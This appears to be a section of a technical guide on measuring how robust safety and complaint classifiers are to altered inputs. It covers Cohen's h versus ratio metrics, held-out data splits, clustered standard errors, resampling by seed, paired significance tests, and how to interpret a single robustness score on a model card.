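Many researchers express the drop in performance as a ratio. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2019) divides a network's accuracy on altered images by its accuracy on unaltered ones and calls the result a robustness score. A network that falls from 90% to 81% and one that falls from 50% to 45% both score 0.90, so readers also need the accuracy on unaltered images.

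Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, examine the performance drop rate, which is 1 minus this ratio. It treats gains and losses unequally, and it is undefined when the original score is zero and the altered score isn't. This matters because the researchers compute it separately for each question, and a model that gets the original question wrong scores zero on it. Leaving out the undefined cases can bias the average. They propose using Cohen's h instead, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions. If p₁ is the accuracy before the change and p₂ the accuracy after it,

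h = 2 · arcsin(√p₂) − 2 · arcsin(√p₁).

It ranges from −π to π, and a negative value means a loss.

| Accuracy before and after | Difference | Ratio | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.80 | −0.93 |
| 0.8 to 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.75 | −0.44 |
| 0.8 to 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.125 | −1.57 |
| 0.1 to 0.8 | +0.7 | 8 | +1.57 |
| 0 to 0.5 | +0.5 | Undefined | +1.57 |

A loss of 0.2 counts for more when it starts from perfect accuracy, because a statistical test could detect it more easily there.

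Ackerman and colleagues average h over the questions in two ways, with and without its sign. On a set of trivia questions, altering the wording lowered the accuracy of the language model Mixtral only from 39% to 36%. Its h, divided by π, averaged −0.04 with the sign and 0.16 without it, so many gains and losses had cancelled out in the signed average. The two steadiest models on this test got only 13% and 16% of the original questions right, so they had few right answers to lose.

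Cohen's h has the same size whether a developer computes it from successes or from errors, which isn't true of a ratio. HiveTraceGuard-Pro kept 91% of its recall on altered requests, but the share of harmful requests it missed tripled. Cohen's h is about 0.31 in size either way. By the usual rule of thumb, values from 0.2 to 0.5 are "small", but the rule doesn't account for how much harm the errors do. It is therefore better to report the FNR and FPR before and after the requests are altered, and to add h only as a supplement. F1 isn't a simple proportion, so h doesn't apply to it directly.

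### A split over four things

To support a claim beyond the pipeline, a test needs material the classifier hasn't trained on. The test can use new seeds, transform families and source datasets, and text from new language models. The earlier results from leaving out one transform or dataset at a time show how much a score can depend on overlap with the training data.

Developers should hold out whole families of transforms, because training on one transform can prepare a classifier for others in the same family. In the 2019 study by Laugros and colleagues, a network trained on ordinary photographs kept 81%, 79% and 87% of its accuracy under three kinds of noise. Training on the first kind alone raised all three figures to 98%. Likewise, training on one kind of blur raised the figures for three others from 74–80% to 94–98%. A developer who trains on one of these noises and holds out another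 therefore learns little about how the classifier handles unfamiliar transforms.

Paraphrasing styles can differ more than these noises do. Pinneri and Louizos tested their preferred training method on ordinary paraphrases and on styles not used in training, including legalese and pirate talk. They conclude that the gains generalise, but the results for two of the larger models are mixed. The table averages the flip rates for replies that the model rated unsafe, ambiguous and safe.

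| Model | Ordinary paraphrases, before and after training | New styles, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5%, 24.7% | 49.7%, 40.6% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9%, 9.1% | 35.9%, 38.5% |

Training removed two thirds of Granite Guardian's flips on ordinary paraphrases, but flips became slightly more common in the new styles. Testing only on ordinary paraphrases would have missed this increase.

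A developer can build the split as follows:

1. Record the original text and source dataset of every example. Keep all copies, translations and paraphrases of a text together.
2. Set aside at least one whole source dataset, then divide the remaining seeds into training and test seeds before altering any of them.
3. Group the transforms into families by their effect on the input, and keep at least one family out of training.
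4. Make some of the test paraphrases with a language model that wrote none of the training text, or have people write them.
5. Build a basic test in which only the seeds are new. Build three more that each add one other new element (a transform family, a source dataset or a generator), and one in which everything is new.
6. Fix the threshold and the F1 formula, have people check a sample of labels for each transform, and compare every altered set with its own seeds.
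7. Reserve a final set that contains both classes, in original and altered form. Score it once, after freezing the model, and publish the result.

The basic test can also serve as the regression test. If the score drops much more on a new source dataset than on a new transform family, the developer should probably collect more varied messages before writing more transforms.

The classifier can't learn from held-out material, so a developer may want to retrain on everything before release, but the released model then isn't the one evaluated on the split. The developer can still test the released model directly on the reserved set, provided that set stays out of the retraining.

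Oblakov and colleagues reserved a set in this way. They hadn't recorded how often they consulted their development sets, so nobody can estimate how much repeated use raised those scores. They tried to remove training rows that resembled the reserved set, but they didn't include that set in the later scan for remaining overlap. The same removal step had left overlap in 21.3% of the Aegis-2.0 requests, so a reserved set needs that scan too. If a team changes its model after seeing the reserved result, the set becomes a development set and the next version needs a new reserved set.

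### Uncertainty when many rows share a seed

HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 12.3% of 2,756 altered harmful requests. If these were independent, the standard error of that rate would be

√(0.123 × 0.877 / 2,756) = 0.006.

The rows come from about 345 requests, each in eight versions, and a request that is hard in one version is probably hard in the others.

The usual correction is the design effect, the factor by which this grouping increases the variance. For groups of m rows with correlation ρ between rows in the same group, it is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With eight versions and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5. The 2,756 rows then give about as much information as 612 independent ones, and the standard error is √4.5 times as large, or 0.013. A correlation of 0.5 means that if the model misses one version of a request, it has a 56% chance of missing any other, compared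 with 12% for a request picked at random.

| Correlation | Design effect | Effective rows | Standard error | 95% interval for the FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,756 | 0.006 | 0.111 to 0.135 |
| 0.25 | 2.75 | 1,002 | 0.010 | 0.103 to 0.143 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 612 | 0.013 | 0.097 to 0.149 |
| 0.62 | 5.3 | 517 | 0.014 | 0.095 to 0.151 |

The last row shows roughly the highest correlation possible, given how much the FNR varies between transforms. It would occur if, whenever the model missed a request under one transform, it also missed that request under every harder transform.

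A real case suggests that the correlation may be lower than 0.5 but far from zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, computed standard errors for MGSM, a test of 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Accounting for the shared questions made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. For DROP, where many questions share a passage, the factor was 3.05. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups beside the number of questions, which for the altered requests would mean printing "795 seeds" next to "6,355 rows".

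The formula also shows that adding transforms does little to reduce the standard error. At a correlation of 0.5, going from eight versions per seed to sixteen would lower it only from 0.0133 to 0.0129, assuming the new transforms are about as hard as the old ones. Doubling the number of seeds instead would lower it to 0.0094.

A developer with the individual predictions doesn't need to assume a correlation. Resampling by seed estimates the uncertainty directly:

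1. From the 345 harmful seeds, draw 345 at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for the 450 benign seeds.
2. For every seed drawn, take the clean version and all eight altered ones.
3. Compute the FNR, FPR, F1, drop and flip rate on this collection.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the values for each measure form its interval.

Resampling individual rows would treat them as independent and could separate altered versions from their seeds. Ackerman and colleagues resample whole groups for a similar reason, and *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a software library that does so. The method suits F1 especially well, because F1 is a ratio and doesn't fit the simple formula above.

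Comparisons between two versions of a model should also use the pairing. Suppose an old filter misses 100 of 1,000 altered complaints and a new one misses 80. McNemar's test, which Chandrahas's library includes, uses only the messages on which the two filters disagree. If the new filter fixed 25 misses and introduced 5, the p-value is about 0.0005, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. If it fixed 100 and introduced 80, the p-value is about 0.16, and the same improvement of 20 could easily be due to chance. The test assumes one row per seed, so it works for a single transform but not for a pool of eight.

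Checking eight transforms separately also makes false alarms more likely. Even if nothing has changed, eight independent tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance of producing at least one. Holm's correction, also in the library, compensates by making the threshold stricter. Oblakov and colleagues used it when they rejected a later round of training for missing more altered harmful requests.

None of this covers the variation between training runs. Three runs of the HiveTraceGuard-Pro recipe had a mean augmented F1 of 0.844. The released model, which was the first of the three, scored 0.852. The team trained the other two later to measure this variation, so the team didn't choose the released model for its score. The mean is still the better estimate of how well the recipe works.

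### Reading "robustness 0.95"

Suppose a company called Parcelwise sells a complaint filter whose model card has one line about robustness: "Robustness: 0.95 (8,000 perturbed messages)". Even if the reader guesses correctly that this is F1, two very different filters could have this score.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints, ordinary messages | 4,000, 4,000 | 7,200, 800 |
| Missed complaints | 200 | 240 |
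| False alarms | 200 | 496 |
| FNR | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| FPR | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| F1 of flagging everything | 0.67 | 0.95 |

Filter B wrongly flags 62% of ordinary messages and is barely better than no filter at all. Other missing facts would also change how a buyer should read the number:

| Missing fact | Possible answer | Effect on the reading |
|---|---|---|
| What the number measures | The share of predictions that stayed the same | Worse: a filter that never flags anything would score 1 |
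| What the number measures | Altered F1 divided by a clean F1 of 0.80 | Worse: the altered F1 is only 0.76 |
| F1 on the unaltered seeds | 0.96 | Better: the transforms did little damage |
| Transforms used in training | None of those in the test | Better: the filter coped with unfamiliar changes |
| When the company split its data | After making the altered copies | Much worse: the filter may have memorised the messages |
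| Label quality | Paraphrasing removed the complaint from 5% of complaints | Better, if the filter didn't learn the same errors: a perfect filter would score about 0.97 |
| Threshold | Tuned on the altered test | Worse: customers' mail won't get its own threshold |
| Use during development | Consulted for 40 versions of the filter | Worse: the company may have selected a lucky result |
| Results by transform | 0.70 on dictated messages | Worse for a shop whose customers dictate |
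| Number of seeds | 100 | No direction, but a much wider interval |

Parcelwise could answer most of these questions in a short paragraph. For Filter A, it might read: "F1 is 0.95 on 8,000 altered messages, half of them complaints, made from 1,000 seeds that we kept out of training and tuning. FNR rose from 0.03 on the seeds to 0.05 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.064, resampled by seed) on the altered messages, and FPR rose from 0.04 to 0.05. Altering the messages changed 6% of predictions. The filter trained on all the transforms in this test except dictation errors, on which its F1 is 0.70."
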